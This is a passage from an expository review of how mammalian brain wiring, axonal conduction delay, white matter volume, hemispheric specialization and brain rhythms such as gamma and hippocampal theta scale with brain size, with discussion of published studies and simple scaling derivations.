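Ordinary structural scans provide a check that doesn't depend on tracing routes. As brains get larger, the corpus callosum, the bundle of fibers between the hemispheres, grows more slowly than the cortex. Each square centimeter of its cross-section serves 90 square centimeters of cortex in the galago, 132 in chimpanzees and 211 in humans. Cross-section alone doesn't determine the number of fibers, because fiber thickness could differ in larger brains.

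The network results are less secure because diffusion imaging misses some real links and produces false ones. *Structural Attributes and Principles of the Neocortical Connectome in the Marmoset Monkey* describes diffusion imaging as only modestly informative when compared with injected tracers, which show the actual paths of axons. Ardesch and colleagues also had only one brain for half the species and combined scans of living animals with scans of preserved brains.

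Tracer studies are consistent with this, though they cover far fewer species. Horvát, Gămănuț and colleagues compared cortical networks in rodents and primates in *Spatial Embedding and Wiring Cost Constrain the Functional Layout*. Lewis, in *Different Brains, Similar Wiring*, reports that connection strength falls exponentially with distance in both mice and macaques, and that long-distance connections are weaker in macaques. If typical fiber length grows less than the brain does, connections that span the whole brain become rarer even when the same exponential rule holds.

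*Connectivity-driven white matter scaling and folding in primate cerebral cortex* (Herculano-Houzel et al., 2010) estimates that the share of cortical neurons sending myelinated axons into the white matter falls roughly as N^(−0.16), where N is the number of cortical neurons. With ten times the neurons, this share would be about 31% lower, but the number of such axons would still be almost seven times higher. The paper infers the share from the surface area of the white matter and an estimate of fiber thickness, not from a direct count of axons.

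### The case for equal connectivity in all mammals

*Conservation of brain connectivity and wiring across the mammalian class* (Assaf, Bouznach and colleagues, 2020) reports, from diffusion MRI of 123 mammal species, that overall connectivity does not depend on brain size. This appears to contradict the finding that connection density falls as neurons are added. Species with fewer links between the hemispheres had better connectivity within each hemisphere, which kept the total about the same.

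In this study, connectivity means the smallest number of steps between two places in the network, averaged over all pairs. Each step runs between brain regions. Tel Aviv University's *Global first at TAU* (2020) describes the steps as synapses, which MRI cannot detect. A region in a dolphin's brain contains far more neurons than one in a bat's, so equal numbers of steps between regions do not imply equal numbers between neurons.

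The two studies need not conflict on density, because a network can lose a large share of its links while its paths hardly lengthen. They still disagree about path length, which Ardesch and colleagues found to increase among primates. *Relation of connectome topology to brain volume across 103 mammalian species* (Puxeddu, Faskowitz and colleagues, 2024) reanalyzed the scans behind Assaf and colleagues' result. It measured path efficiency relative to artificial networks of the same size and density, and found that smaller brains did better at sending signals along the shortest routes. The raw average path length can therefore stay constant while larger brains do worse relative to this benchmark.

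Suarez, Yovel and colleagues (2022) used the same collection of scans in *A connectomics-based taxonomy of mammals* and found that the proportions of short, medium and long links are similar across orders of mammals, such as bats, rodents and primates, even though density differs. This is difficult to reconcile with a general loss of long links in larger brains. But each order contains both small and large brains, so comparing orders could hide a trend within one of them. For example, the proportion of long links may fall with brain size among primates even if it does not across mammals as a whole.

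### Modules and specialization

All the species that Suarez and colleagues examined had small-world networks, so large brains keep both local clusters and short paths. Puxeddu and colleagues found that the clusters, or modules, are denser and more compact in larger brains. The longest links in larger brains also more often join different modules, so scarce long-distance wiring seems to go where it shortens paths the most.

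Wildenberg and colleagues used artificial neural networks to test whether optimizing for performance can also produce sparse wiring. They trained networks of different sizes on cognitive tasks and added a penalty either for creating and maintaining connections or for activity. With the penalty on connections, larger networks had fewer connections per node. Sparse wiring can therefore be the best design when connections are penalized, but the experiment does not show that it would still be best without that penalty.

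A brain that uses limited wiring as efficiently as possible may still do worse than one with unlimited space for wires. Distant modules have to share fewer long fibers and rely more on relays, and damage to a fiber bundle leaves fewer alternative routes. Ardesch and colleagues suggest that having fewer alternative routes might make the human brain more vulnerable to strokes, but they did not test this.

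The size of the loss probably depends on the task. Analyzing separate parts of an image, for example, requires mostly local processing, so adding modules increases capacity without requiring many long links. Combining arbitrary information from distant modules depends much more on the fibers between them. None of these anatomical studies measured how well animals do either kind of task, so they don't show how much a given fall in density reduces ability.

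Specialization can make added neurons more useful. A module that does new work gives the brain a wider range of abilities, while one that duplicates another's work adds little except a backup. In Ardesch and colleagues' data, the wiring of the left and right hemispheres is less alike in larger primate brains, as one would expect if the hemispheres were dividing up the work. Slow signaling between the hemispheres may be another reason to divide it.

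## Conduction delay in larger brains

The time a signal takes to cross a brain is the length of the axon divided by its conduction speed. Axons are longer in larger brains, so delays grow unless the axons also conduct faster. Thicker axons conduct faster, but they also enlarge the brain, which lengthens every path.

Thickening an axon speeds up conduction more if the axon is myelinated. Speed is proportional to diameter in a myelinated axon, so doubling the diameter doubles the speed. Without myelin, speed rises as about the square root of diameter, so doubling the diameter adds only about 41%. In *Segregation of the Brain into Gray and White Matter*, Quan Wen and Dmitri Chklovskii used these two rules to estimate the shortest possible delay for a given number of neurons, starting with small local circuits with unmyelinated wiring.

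### Delay in a fully connected circuit

Suppose that n neurons sit close together, and the axon of each passes near enough to a dendrite of every other for a synapse to form. Only 10 to 30% of such close approaches become synapses, but Wen and Chklovskii ignored this factor because they wanted only rough estimates.

If the circuit is ℓ wide and its wires have diameter d, the average delay is:

t ≈ ℓ / (β√d)

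Here β is the speed constant, about 1 meter per second for a wire 1 micrometer thick. Increasing d speeds up the signals but also increases ℓ, because thicker wires make the circuit larger. When the wires are very thin, synapses fill nearly all the space, so thinning the wires further slows the signals without making the circuit much smaller. When the wires are very thick, they fill nearly all the space, so doubling their diameter doubles the width of the circuit but raises the speed by only 41%. The delay is shortest in between, where wires and synapses take up similar amounts of space.

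At that point, the volume of the circuit is roughly the volume of its synapses. With n neurons making n contacts each, there are n² synapses, so if each has volume v:

ℓ³ ≈ n² × v, and therefore ℓ ≈ n^(2/3) × v^(1/3)

The best wire diameter is about the width of a synapse, v^(1/3). Putting both results into the formula for delay gives:

t ≈ n^(2/3) × v^(1/6) / β

Ten times as many neurons means 4.6 times the delay. If a synapse takes up about a cubic micrometer, the delay is about half a millisecond for 10,000 neurons and about 50 milliseconds for the 10 million in a mouse's cortex. For the 10 billion that Wen and Chklovskii assigned to the human cortex, it is almost 5 seconds.

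One estimate assumes that a local circuit can tolerate a delay of at most one millisecond, because a neuron's pulse and the rise of the response at a synapse each last about that long. This limits a fully connected circuit to about 10,000 neurons, roughly the number in a cortical column, a small cylinder of cortex that runs through all its layers. The match is less impressive than it looks because the one-millisecond tolerance is a reasonable guess, and allowing 5 milliseconds would raise the limit 11-fold.

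### Delay with one long axon per neuron

A large brain can be much faster if it gives up full connection. Suppose that each of N neurons sends one long myelinated axon, of length L and diameter D, to some other part of the brain. The delay is:

T ≈ L / (B × D)

The constant B is about 5 meters per second for each micrometer of diameter. If these axons fill the brain and are about as long as it is wide, the fixed-number rule derived earlier gives the brain a volume of N^(3/2) × D³. Its width, and so the length of each axon, is the cube root of that:

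L ≈ √N × D

Substituting this length into the formula for delay gives:

T ≈ (√N × D) / (B × D) = √N / B

Doubling the thickness of every axon doubles the speed of the signals, but it also makes the brain twice as wide and eight times its original volume. Each signal then has twice as far to travel, so it takes as long as before.

| Neurons | Delay if fully connected | Delay with one long axon each |
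|---|---|---|
| 10 million (mouse cortex) | 50 milliseconds | 0.6 milliseconds |
| 10 billion (roughly human cortex) | 5 seconds | 20 milliseconds |
| 100 billion | 22 seconds | 63 milliseconds |

The last row extends the formulas to a cortex with several times as many neurons as ours. In a fifth of a second, a brain with a 20-millisecond delay can send ten long-distance signals in sequence, while one with a 63-millisecond delay can send only three. Wen and Chklovskii treat delay as a disadvantage because an animal has limited time to respond, and a slower brain can fit fewer steps into that time. Longer delays would have much less effect on work that many parts of the brain do at once, without waiting for one another.

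These estimates are reliable only to within a factor of about ten, because the derivation drops all numerical constants near one. It also assumes that every long axon has the same diameter, ignores synaptic delays, and keeps the number of connections per neuron fixed. Wen and Chklovskii fixed that number because nobody knows how much speed a brain should give up for an extra connection. For the same reason, nobody can use the formula to calculate the best brain size.

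### The cost of holding delay constant

Axon diameter cancels out of the delay exactly only in a brain made entirely of long axons. A real brain also contains gray matter, so its volume is about G + N × L × D², where G is the volume of gray matter and N × L × D² is the volume of the long axons. If white matter is only a small part of the brain, thickening the axons makes them faster without enlarging the brain much, so the delay falls. It can approach its lower limit, √N/B, but never reach it.

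The same equations show how expensive the approach becomes. A delay of T requires axons of diameter L/(B × T). Substituting this into N × L × D² and dividing by the brain's volume, L³, gives white matter's share of the brain:

White matter share ≈ N / (B × T)² = (floor / T)²

| Delay | White matter share | Brain volume relative to gray matter |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times the floor | 11% | 1.1 times |
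| 2 times the floor | 25% | 1.3 times |
| 1.4 times the floor | 50% | 2 times |
| 1.1 times the floor | 83% | 5.8 times |

Reducing conduction delay from three to two times the minimum makes the brain only slightly larger, but reducing it from 1.4 to 1.1 times the minimum nearly triples the brain's size.

Suppose a human brain were enlarged so that its number of neurons and volume of gray matter both doubled, with white matter starting at 40% of the cortex, about its present share. If the axons kept their present thickness, the cortex would become about 2.2 times as large and delays would grow by about 31%. Thickening the axons enough to hold delays constant would raise white matter's share to 80% and make the cortex six times as large. With 2.5 times as many neurons, the required share would reach 100%, so no axon thickness could keep delays from growing.

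The calculation starts from the measured share of white matter, so it does not depend on the uncertain constants. But it assumes that the same fraction of neurons send long axons in the larger brain, and that fraction seems to fall as primate brains grow. A smaller fraction would ease the problem but leave fewer long connections. Karbowski reached a similar conclusion with a different argument. If a growing brain added cortical areas while keeping both the delay and the average connectivity between them constant, its white matter would have to grow far faster than its gray matter, because the ratio of white to gray matter volume depends on the cube of the number of areas.

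### Why long axons run separately

Long axons also slow any local circuit they pass through, because they push its neurons apart. Thickening the local wires cannot make up for this, because conduction speed increases less than proportionally with diameter. Wen and Chklovskii calculated that if long axons take up a tenth as much space as the local tissue, local delays grow by roughly a tenth.

A brain can limit the damage by routing each long axon out of the gray matter as soon as possible, through white matter, and back into the gray matter near its target. The detour makes the axon longer but leaves the local circuits more compact. Too many separate bundles would cause a different problem, because neurons next to a bundle have to reach around it or farther to the other side to find enough local partners. The balance between the two effects gives a best thickness for a block of gray matter:

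R ≈ n^(7/9) × d^(5/3) / D^(2/3)

With 10,000 potential local partners per neuron and wires 1 micrometer thick, R is about 1.3 millimeters, well within the range found in mammals. The theory also predicts that cortical thickness grows only as brain volume to the power 0.15, close to the measured exponent of 0.11.

The theory fits small brains less well. When long axons take up little space, it predicts a mass of gray matter with bundles of axons running through it, as in the striatum, a structure deep in the brain. But a mouse's cortex is a smooth sheet. Wen and Chklovskii acknowledge the mismatch and suggest that other demands on development or connectivity might explain it. Minimizing delay may therefore account for much of the layout of large brains, but it cannot be the only thing that shaped the cortex.

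### Fast and slow axons in real brains

In 2008, Samuel Wang and colleagues compared white matter in mammals from shrews to whales. They concluded that the fastest axons cross the neocortex in about 1 to 5 milliseconds regardless of brain size, because the thickest axons are thicker in larger brains. These thicker axons take up more space. *The brain timewise*, a review of timing in the brain, likewise puts the shortest crossing time between the hemispheres at under 5 milliseconds in all mammals.

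Typical axons do not thicken enough to offset the longer distances in larger brains. *Distribution of axon diameters in cortical white matter* reports median diameters of 0.51 to 0.59 micrometers in the corpus callosum of two human brains and 0.58 in that of a macaque, whose brain is far smaller. The rare 9-micrometer human axons are thicker than any found in the macaque, where the largest was 6.5 micrometers across. At 5 meters per second for each micrometer of diameter, a typical human callosal axon would take about 55 milliseconds to carry a signal 15 centimeters, more than ten times as long as a 9-micrometer axon.

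Phillips, Stimpson and colleagues (2015), in *The corpus callosum in primates*, used electron microscope images to estimate how long signals take to cross the corpus callosum in 14 species of monkeys and apes, including humans. The largest brain weighed 97 times as much as the smallest. Crossing times ranged from 11 to 38 milliseconds for axons of median diameter, and from 3 to 9 milliseconds for axons at the 95th percentile of diameter. In both groups, axons were thicker in larger brains, but only enough to make up for part of the extra distance. This is compatible with Wang and colleagues' result, since the very thickest axons could keep pace with brain size even if the top 5% as a whole fall slightly behind.

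The square-root formula gives roughly the right delay for humans but overstates how fast delay grows among primates. Primates gain neurons roughly in proportion to brain mass, so the 97-fold range in mass should produce nearly a tenfold range in √N/B, but the median delay varied only 3.5-fold. Signals would take only 4.6 times as long to cross a brain 97 times as large even if its axons were no faster, because width grows as the cube root of volume. A likely reason for the mismatch is that white matter takes up a smaller share of a small brain, which leaves delays in small brains further above their minimum.

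Caminiti and colleagues measured callosal axons in macaques, chimpanzees and humans in *Evolution amplified processing with temporally dispersed slow neuronal connectivity in primates* (2009) and found a similar pattern. Average diameter was slightly greater in chimpanzees than in macaques, because chimpanzees had more large axons, but did not increase further in humans. Because the paths are longer and conduction is almost no faster, the expected delay between the hemispheres doubles from macaque to human. The spread between the fastest and slowest connections roughly triples.

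A brain has room for very fast connections for a few signals but not for most, because the space an axon needs grows as the square of its diameter. If 1% of axons become ten times as thick, that 1% takes up as much space as all the axons did before, so white matter roughly doubles. If only 0.1% do, white matter grows by about 10%. Making every axon ten times as thick would multiply white matter by 100, even before counting the longer paths in the enlarged brain.

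Fast connections mainly serve the senses and movement. According to *Network causality, axonal computations, and Poffenberger*, tracer studies in monkeys found that the thicker, and therefore faster, callosal axons come from the primary motor, touch and visual areas. Thinner ones come from the prefrontal, parietal and temporal association areas, which combine information from several sources. If more brainpower requires more of this combining, the speed of typical axons matters more than that of the fastest ones. Length also has some influence on thickness. *Short-range human cortico-cortical white matter fibers have thinner axons* reports that axons in long-range human fibers are thicker and more heavily myelinated than those in short-range fibers. But thick and thin axons run side by side in the brain's longest bundles, so length cannot explain all the variation in thickness.

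Electrical recordings can make conduction in the brain seem faster than it is because, according to *Distribution of axon diameters in cortical white matter*, they tend to pick up fast axons more often than slow ones. Anatomical estimates include the slow axons, and *The brain timewise* puts the full range of delays in the human corpus callosum at 3 to 300 milliseconds.

Slow axons may also be useful. A neuron usually fires when several inputs arrive close together. If one input travels along an axon with a 10-millisecond delay and another along an axon with a 40-millisecond delay, they arrive together only when the second signal starts 30 milliseconds earlier, so the neuron can detect a pattern in time. Robert Miller, who co-wrote *Distribution of axon diameters in cortical white matter*, has proposed that differences in delay help people distinguish consonants such as "b" and "p". A wider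 range of delays would let a larger brain recognize longer patterns. This idea comes mostly from theory and simulations, but if it is right, a model that treats every added millisecond as harmful overstates the disadvantage of size. Some brain rhythms keep similar frequencies across mammals, though, which suggests that at least some processes need stable timing.

### Keeping fast work in one hemisphere

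A brain can also avoid long delays by arranging its work so that fewer signals have to cross it. James Ringo and colleagues proposed in *Time is of the essence* (1994) that this is why the two hemispheres specialize. They estimated that a signal takes more than 25 milliseconds to travel one way along a myelinated fiber of average size between the human temporal lobes, on opposite sides of the brain.

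A single crossing between hemispheres might be tolerable, but some computations may need neurons to exchange signals repeatedly until their activity settles. Ten crossings in sequence would take at least 250 milliseconds in conduction alone. The few thick fibers could carry signals faster, but Ringo and colleagues argued that they lack the capacity for finely detailed work. Gathering all the neurons for such a task in one hemisphere would be quicker. Tasks that share neurons would then tend to end up on the same side, making the hemispheres different.

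They also ran a simulation using an artificial neural network with connections modeled on macaque anatomy (described in Hänggi, Fövenyi and colleagues, 2014, *The hypothesis of neuronal interconnectivity as a function of brain size*). They trained small-brain and large-brain versions to tell patterns apart, then removed the links between the hemispheres. Performance fell further and faster in the small-brain version, so the large-brain version had come to depend less on those links. The result shows that learning can make hemispheres more independent when signals between them are slow, but not that this happened in evolution.

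The conjecture predicts that larger brains have relatively fewer connections between the hemispheres, and that their hemispheres differ more in what they do. Ringo and colleagues expected elephants and whales to be highly specialized. If they are right, a larger brain can avoid part of the delay, but has less of its tissue available for any one fast task.

### Tests in people and other mammals

Hänggi and colleagues tested the prediction about connections in 69 women and 69 men, most of them university students. They used diffusion MRI to trace fiber routes among 90 brain regions, then counted the routes within and between the hemispheres. They divided the participants equally into a small-brain group, with an average volume of 1,089 cubic centimeters, and a large-brain group, with an average of 1,264.

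| Average per person | Small brains | Large brains | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain volume (cubic centimeters) | 1,089 | 1,264 | +16% |
| Routes within hemispheres | 589,000 | 706,000 | +20% |
| Routes between hemispheres | 129,000 | 142,000 | +10% |
| Ratio of between to within | 0.218 | 0.201 | −8% |

The difference is in the predicted direction. Most of the small brains belonged to women and most of the large ones to men, so Hänggi and colleagues also compared brains within each sex and found the same pattern. The sexes did not differ when 27 women and 27 men were matched for brain size. The pattern therefore seems to follow brain size rather than sex, contrary to a widely publicized claim that women's brains have more connections between the hemispheres.

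The evidence is weaker than the paper's statistics make it look. The main test compared absolute increases in the two counts. Routes within hemispheres were more than four times as numerous, so their count would have risen by more even if both kinds had grown by the same percentage. The ratio is a fairer measure, and brain size explained only about 7% of its variation. The correlation between the ratio and brain size was not statistically significant within either sex. In the smallest and largest brains, the ratio rose with size instead of falling. Leaving out those 30 people strengthened the correlation, but the researchers chose the cutoffs after seeing the data.

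Tracing software also misses long fibers more often than short ones, which could make large brains appear to have fewer links between the hemispheres than they do. To check this, Hänggi and colleagues compared the volume of a 5-millimeter-wide slice of the corpus callosum with that of the remaining white matter, and again the ratio fell with brain size. But the volume of a slice of fixed width scales with its area, and area grows more slowly than total volume when proportions stay the same. A 16% increase in brain volume would therefore lower the ratio by about 5% without any change in wiring. Their comparison across species has the same weakness, because it divides the area of the corpus callosum by brain size. Ardesch and colleagues avoided the problem by comparing the area of the callosum with that of the cortex, and still found that the callosum was relatively smaller in larger primate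 brains.

Even a clear shortage of links would not show that delay caused it. Long fibers also take up space, so a need to save volume would reduce their number too. Fiber length gives a slightly more specific test. Hänggi and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people with longer callosal fibers had smaller callosal areas, and length accounted for about a quarter of the variation. This fits the delay hypothesis, but it could also reflect the extra material that longer fibers need.

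*Hemispheric asymmetries and brain size in mammals* (Ocklenburg, El Basbasse and colleagues, 2023) tested the prediction about specialization more directly. The team collected published data on limb preference, such as handedness in people and paw preference in cats, for 28 species. If slow crossings drive specialization, species with larger brains should have fewer individuals with no preference. The team registered this hypothesis before collecting the data, along with two others: that left preferences would become more common, and that right preferences would too. They tested all three against brain mass and, for 17 of the species, the number of neurons.

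Only the prediction about right preferences held, and it held for both measures of size. Left preferences became less common in larger brains, and the share of animals without a preference, about 30% on average, showed no significant trend. Delay gives no reason to prefer one side, so a shift from left to right does not support the conjecture. Ocklenburg and colleagues suggest that social life may matter too, because animals that coordinate can benefit from favoring the same side.

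This counts against a simple version of the conjecture, though not decisively. Limb preference is only one kind of asymmetry, and it may not depend on the rapid, detailed exchanges Ringo and colleagues had in mind. Primates were overrepresented in the sample, and several of the other species were marsupials, which have no corpus callosum and connect their hemispheres by another route. Language or face recognition would be a better test in people, but comparable data on other species are scarce. According to *Imaging evolution of the primate brain*, nobody has yet comprehensively compared how primates divide functions between the hemispheres. Hänggi and colleagues found reports of one-sided behavior in elephants and whales, such as elephants favoring one side when using their trunks, but no studies of specialization in the brain.

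## Brain rhythms that keep their timing as brains grow

Signals take longer to cross a larger brain, yet most brain rhythms run at about the same speed in a mouse as in a person. A brain rhythm, or oscillation, is a regular rise and fall in how readily a group of neurons fires. Typically, inhibitory neurons fire together and briefly silence the neurons around them, which become easier to excite again as the inhibition wears off. When thousands of neurons go through this cycle together, electrodes in the brain or on the scalp pick up a wave. Its frequency is the number of cycles per second, measured in hertz (Hz), so each cycle lasts 100 milliseconds at 10 Hz and 25 milliseconds at 40 Hz.

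A neuron can combine only inputs that arrive close together in time. A rhythm narrows this window, because a signal has little effect if it arrives while the receiving neurons are inhibited. A typical human callosal axon takes 55 milliseconds to carry a signal 15 centimeters, which is about half a cycle at 10 Hz but more than two cycles at 40 Hz.

Some tasks tolerate much longer delays than others. *The brain timewise* gives windows of 20 to 50 milliseconds for recognizing consonants and 200 to 300 milliseconds for syllables. Signals from different senses can arrive 100 to 250 milliseconds apart and still seem to belong to one event.

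### Frequencies across mammals

*Scaling Brain Size, Keeping Timing* (Buzsáki, Logothetis and Singer, 2013) reports that brain volume varies 17,000-fold across mammals, but the frequencies of most brain rhythms hardly change. The largest of these brains would be about 26 times as wide as the smallest. If cycles lengthened in proportion to width, a 40 Hz rhythm in the smallest brain would run at about 1.6 Hz in the largest.

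The table combines their figures with frequency ranges from *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex*.

| Rhythm | Where or when it appears | Frequency | Change in larger brains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow waves | Cortex, deep sleep | 0.5–4 Hz | Little |
| Alpha | Cortex, quiet wakefulness | 7–12 Hz | Little |
| Sleep spindles | Cortex and thalamus, sleep | 10–18 Hz | Little |
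| Gamma | Cortex, attention and sensory processing | 30–80 Hz | Little |
| Ripples | Hippocampus, rest and sleep | 160–180 Hz in mice, 110 Hz in humans | Slower by about a third |
| Theta | Hippocampus, movement and memory | 6–10 Hz in rodents, 1–4 Hz in humans | Several times slower |

Buzsáki and his coauthors assembled the comparison from published recordings and plotted frequency against brain weight. Their example traces include alpha from humans, macaques and dogs, and spindles from humans, cats, rabbits and rats. Different laboratories made these recordings in different ways, so the comparison is good for ruling out a tenfold slowing but less reliable for detecting small shifts.

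Comparing rhythms across species may also be circular, because researchers usually name a rhythm after its frequency band. If they call a wave "alpha" only when it falls between about 7 and 12 Hz, alpha will have the same frequency in every species. Buzsáki and colleagues acknowledge that the names are a poor guide to mechanism. But they find that the waves' shape, duration and accompanying behavior are similar across species, which makes it more likely that they are comparing the same rhythms.

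Other bodily rhythms slow with size. Breathing ranges from about 100 breaths a minute in mice to one breath every two minutes in large aquatic mammals. Neurons generate that rhythm too, so nervous systems can evolve slower rhythms when these are useful. Buzsáki and colleagues conclude that the constant frequencies of brain rhythms meet a need that all mammals share. For example, neurons take about as long to sum their inputs in large brains as in small ones, and the proteins that contract muscles work at similar speeds.

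They also argue that learning requires fixed timing, because a synapse strengthens or weakens depending on when its input arrives relative to the receiving neuron's pulse. This argument is weaker, because the timing rule does not seem to be the same in all mammals. *Variation and convergence* reports that synapses in young rodents typically strengthen when the input comes up to 20 milliseconds before the pulse. In adult human tissue, the window runs from about 5 milliseconds before the pulse to 100 milliseconds after it. Age may explain part of the difference.

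### How distant areas stay in step

Many rhythms can keep their frequency in a larger brain because small circuits generate them. Gamma, for example, comes from nearby inhibitory and excitatory neurons acting on each other, and adding more of these circuits need not slow any one of them. Similarly, the frequency of sleep spindles can depend on the properties of cells and synapses in the thalamus, a relay structure deep in the brain.

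A constant frequency is therefore weak evidence that larger brains have overcome their delays. Both hemispheres could oscillate at 40 Hz in a brain of any size without being synchronized. Synchrony over long distances is harder to explain, and experiments have found it in gamma rhythms, including between the hemispheres.

Fast axons are one explanation for how rhythms keep their timing in larger brains. Buzsáki and colleagues put the distance between the hemispheres at about 5 to 10 millimeters in mice and 70 to 140 millimeters in humans. At 5 meters per second, a signal crosses in 1 to 2 milliseconds in mice and 14 to 28 milliseconds in humans, which is more than half of a 40 Hz cycle. To cut the human delay to 5 milliseconds, a fifth of a cycle, the signal would have to travel at 14 to 28 meters per second. An axon would have to be about 3 to 6 micrometers thick to conduct that fast, and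 human brains have some axons of that size but not many.

Buzsáki and colleagues propose that this small minority of thick axons preserves the timing of brain rhythms while most axons stay thin. Some of the thick axons may belong to inhibitory neurons, whose long-range axons can be up to 3 micrometers thick in rats. Inhibition controls when other neurons can fire, so a few fast inhibitory connections might synchronize many cells. But at the time, nobody had identified which neurons the thickest axons came from.

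Distant circuits may also synchronize without especially fast axons. Buzsáki and colleagues cite mathematical and simulation studies in which oscillators synchronize despite conduction delays. The oscillators need similar natural frequencies, and at least three of them must influence one another in both directions. Suppose two areas each exchange signals with a third, and every signal takes 20 milliseconds to arrive. The third area's pulses reach the other two simultaneously, so those two can synchronize with each other despite the delay.

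This works because a rhythm repeats, so a pulse that arrives late is still a good guide to the next one. Synchrony does not make new information travel faster. If something unexpected happens in one outer area, a signal about it still takes 40 milliseconds to reach the other outer area through the third area. A large brain could therefore be well synchronized but slow to react.

In deep sleep, slow waves travel over the cortex, usually from front to back. Massimini, Huber and colleagues (2004), in *The sleep slow oscillation as a traveling wave*, estimated their speed over the human scalp at 1.2 to 7.0 meters per second. Buzsáki and colleagues compare this with 0.02 to 0.1 meters per second in rats, and suggest that the faster human waves let corresponding regions reach their targets in about the same time in both species.

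Human and rat waves differ more in speed than the brains differ in size. A human wave would cover 15 centimeters in about 20 to 125 milliseconds, while a rat wave would take 200 milliseconds to a second to cover 2 centimeters, roughly the length of a rat's brain. The rat waves are also slower than most estimates for thin axons in gray matter, so much of their travel time is probably the time each group of neurons takes to activate the next. Speed over the scalp may also differ from speed along the folded cortex underneath. The comparison is therefore poor evidence that faster axons alone keep the waves on time.

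Waking rhythms also travel. *Global Neuromagnetic Cortical Fields Have Non-Zero Velocity* compiles speeds of 4 to 8 meters per second for human alpha waves. At 6 meters per second, a wave takes 25 milliseconds, or a quarter of a 10 Hz cycle, to cover 15 centimeters. Two areas that far apart can therefore share a frequency but peak at different times.

### Why hippocampal theta slows down

The main exception to constant timing is theta, a rhythm of the hippocampus, a brain structure important for memory and navigation. Buzsáki and colleagues give its frequency as 6 to 10 Hz in rodents, 4 to 6 Hz in carnivores and 1 to 4 Hz in humans.

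They suggest that the hippocampus slows down because it works as one large module. The neocortex can grow by adding modules that are wired mostly within themselves, but many hippocampal neurons connect across a large part of the structure. As the hippocampus grows, these connections get longer, and thickening them all to keep the delay constant would take a lot of space.

Theta also moves along the rat hippocampus as a wave, with one end half a cycle behind the other. In a hippocampus four times as long, a wave traveling at the same speed would take four times as long to cross, so an 8 Hz rhythm would have to slow to 2 Hz to keep the half-cycle lag. Buzsáki and colleagues present the link between delay and slower theta as speculation.

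Brain size is probably not the only influence on theta frequency. In *Behaviourally modulated hippocampal theta oscillations in the ferret*, Dunn, Town and colleagues (2022) recorded three rats and three ferrets as they ran toward lights and sounds. Theta ran at 6 to 13 Hz in the rats and 4 to 7 Hz in the ferrets. The ferret range is close to that of other carnivores, including dogs, whose brains are much larger, so shared ancestry may explain part of the difference from rodents.

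Absence seizures, which briefly interrupt awareness, show a similar divide. Their characteristic rhythm runs at 3 to 4 Hz in humans and at a similar frequency in monkeys, cats and ferrets, but at 5 to 10 Hz in rodents. *Variation and convergence* describes a possible explanation, based on the receptors for an inhibitory transmitter, that would not involve axon length. Comparing only rodents with humans can make such a difference look like an effect of brain size.

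The human hippocampus can also produce faster theta. In *Functionally distinct high and low theta oscillations in the human hippocampus*, neurosurgical patients moved through a virtual environment while electrodes recorded rhythms from 2 to 14 Hz. A rhythm near 8 Hz was prominent toward the back of the hippocampus, and its frequency varied with the speed of movement. A slower rhythm near 3 Hz was more common toward the front, and its frequency did not vary with speed. The size of the human hippocampus therefore does not restrict all of it to slow rhythms, though size might still limit the distance over which a fast rhythm can stay coordinated.

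Newer recordings link a slow rhythm to memory. In *A learning-evoked slow-oscillatory architecture paces population activity for offline reactivation*, Causse, Curot and colleagues (2026) studied 27 people who had electrodes implanted to locate the source of their epilepsy. The participants learned which members of an invented community knew each other. Bursts of a rhythm peaking at 2.38 Hz became stronger in the hippocampus during learning and recall, and participants later remembered best the photographs that had evoked the strongest response.

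The rhythm also coordinated activity in the medial temporal lobe, which includes the hippocampus and neighboring regions. Neurons there fired more closely in time with it than with rhythms near 1 or 6 Hz, and gamma activity in different regions lined up with it. Causse and colleagues suggest that a slower rhythm may help a larger network communicate without slowing the local activity within each cycle. They do not claim it is the direct equivalent of rodent theta, and a study of humans alone cannot show that brain size caused the slowing.

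It's also unclear whether a slower rhythm makes memory slower. At 2.38 Hz a cycle lasts 420 milliseconds, compared with 125 at 8 Hz, so there are less than a third as many cycles per second. But each slow cycle has room for about 17 cycles of 40 Hz gamma instead of 5, so the human hippocampus might do the same amount of work in larger batches.

### Solved problem or rising price

Constant rhythms are compatible with two views of conduction delay. Evolution may have solved the problem, so that larger brains need not be slower. Or larger brains may need more axon volume to keep timing constant. Buzsáki and colleagues are closer to the second view. They argue that timing takes priority over other features of brain design, and that the need for thicker axons should offset some of the benefits of size.

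The share of the brain that fast axons fill depends on how their number grows with brain size. In a brain twice as wide, an axon has to be twice as long and twice as thick to keep the same delay, so it takes up eight times the volume. The brain is also eight times as large, so a fixed number of fast axons would take up the same share of it. If their number instead grew in proportion to brain volume, as the number of neurons roughly does in primates, their share would grow eightfold, for example from 1% to 8%.

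Counting thick axons across species and measuring the space they take up would help settle which view is right. Total white matter is a less useful guide because it would expand even if the same fibers merely got longer. Buzsáki and colleagues nonetheless treat its increase, from 6% of the neocortex in hedgehogs to over 40% in humans, as a sign that larger brains have more long connections and thicker axons.

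Researchers would also need to measure how quickly distant areas exchange new information, using the same task and similar electrodes in brains of different sizes. Nobody seems to have done this for a wide range of mammals, but in *Cerebral cortical processing time is elongated in human brain evolution* (2022), Itoh, Konoike and colleagues made a related comparison within the auditory system. They played sounds to 18 people, one chimpanzee, seven rhesus monkeys and four marmosets, and timed the responses with scalp electrodes. The N1 wave, which marks the detection of a sound, peaked after 43 milliseconds in marmosets, 51 in rhesus monkeys, 59 in the chimpanzee and 104 in humans.

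Most of this slowing seems to happen within the cortex, because the first neurons in the auditory cortex respond after about 10 to 20 milliseconds in marmosets, macaques and humans. N1 timing followed the number of cortical neurons more closely than brain radius, so Itoh and colleagues attribute the human delay mainly to extra processing. But neuron number and brain radius rise together, so their effects are hard to separate with only four species, and the timing of an earlier wave fitted brain radius better.

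The result makes it hard to treat constant rhythms as proof of constant speed. The human response takes about twice as long as the rhesus monkey's to reach what appears to be the same stage, even though most cortical rhythms have similar frequencies in both species. The delay still increases much less than brain weight, since a human brain is about 160 times as heavy as a marmoset's but its N1 comes only 2.4 times as late. Itoh and colleagues suggest that slower processing lets the human brain combine sounds over a longer period, which could help it understand speech.

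Elephants and whales would provide a stronger test, because some have brains several times as large as ours. There is especially little evidence from elephants. *The missing cost of ecological sleep loss* describes a study in which researchers inferred sleep in two wild elephants from motion sensors in their trunks, without recording brain activity.

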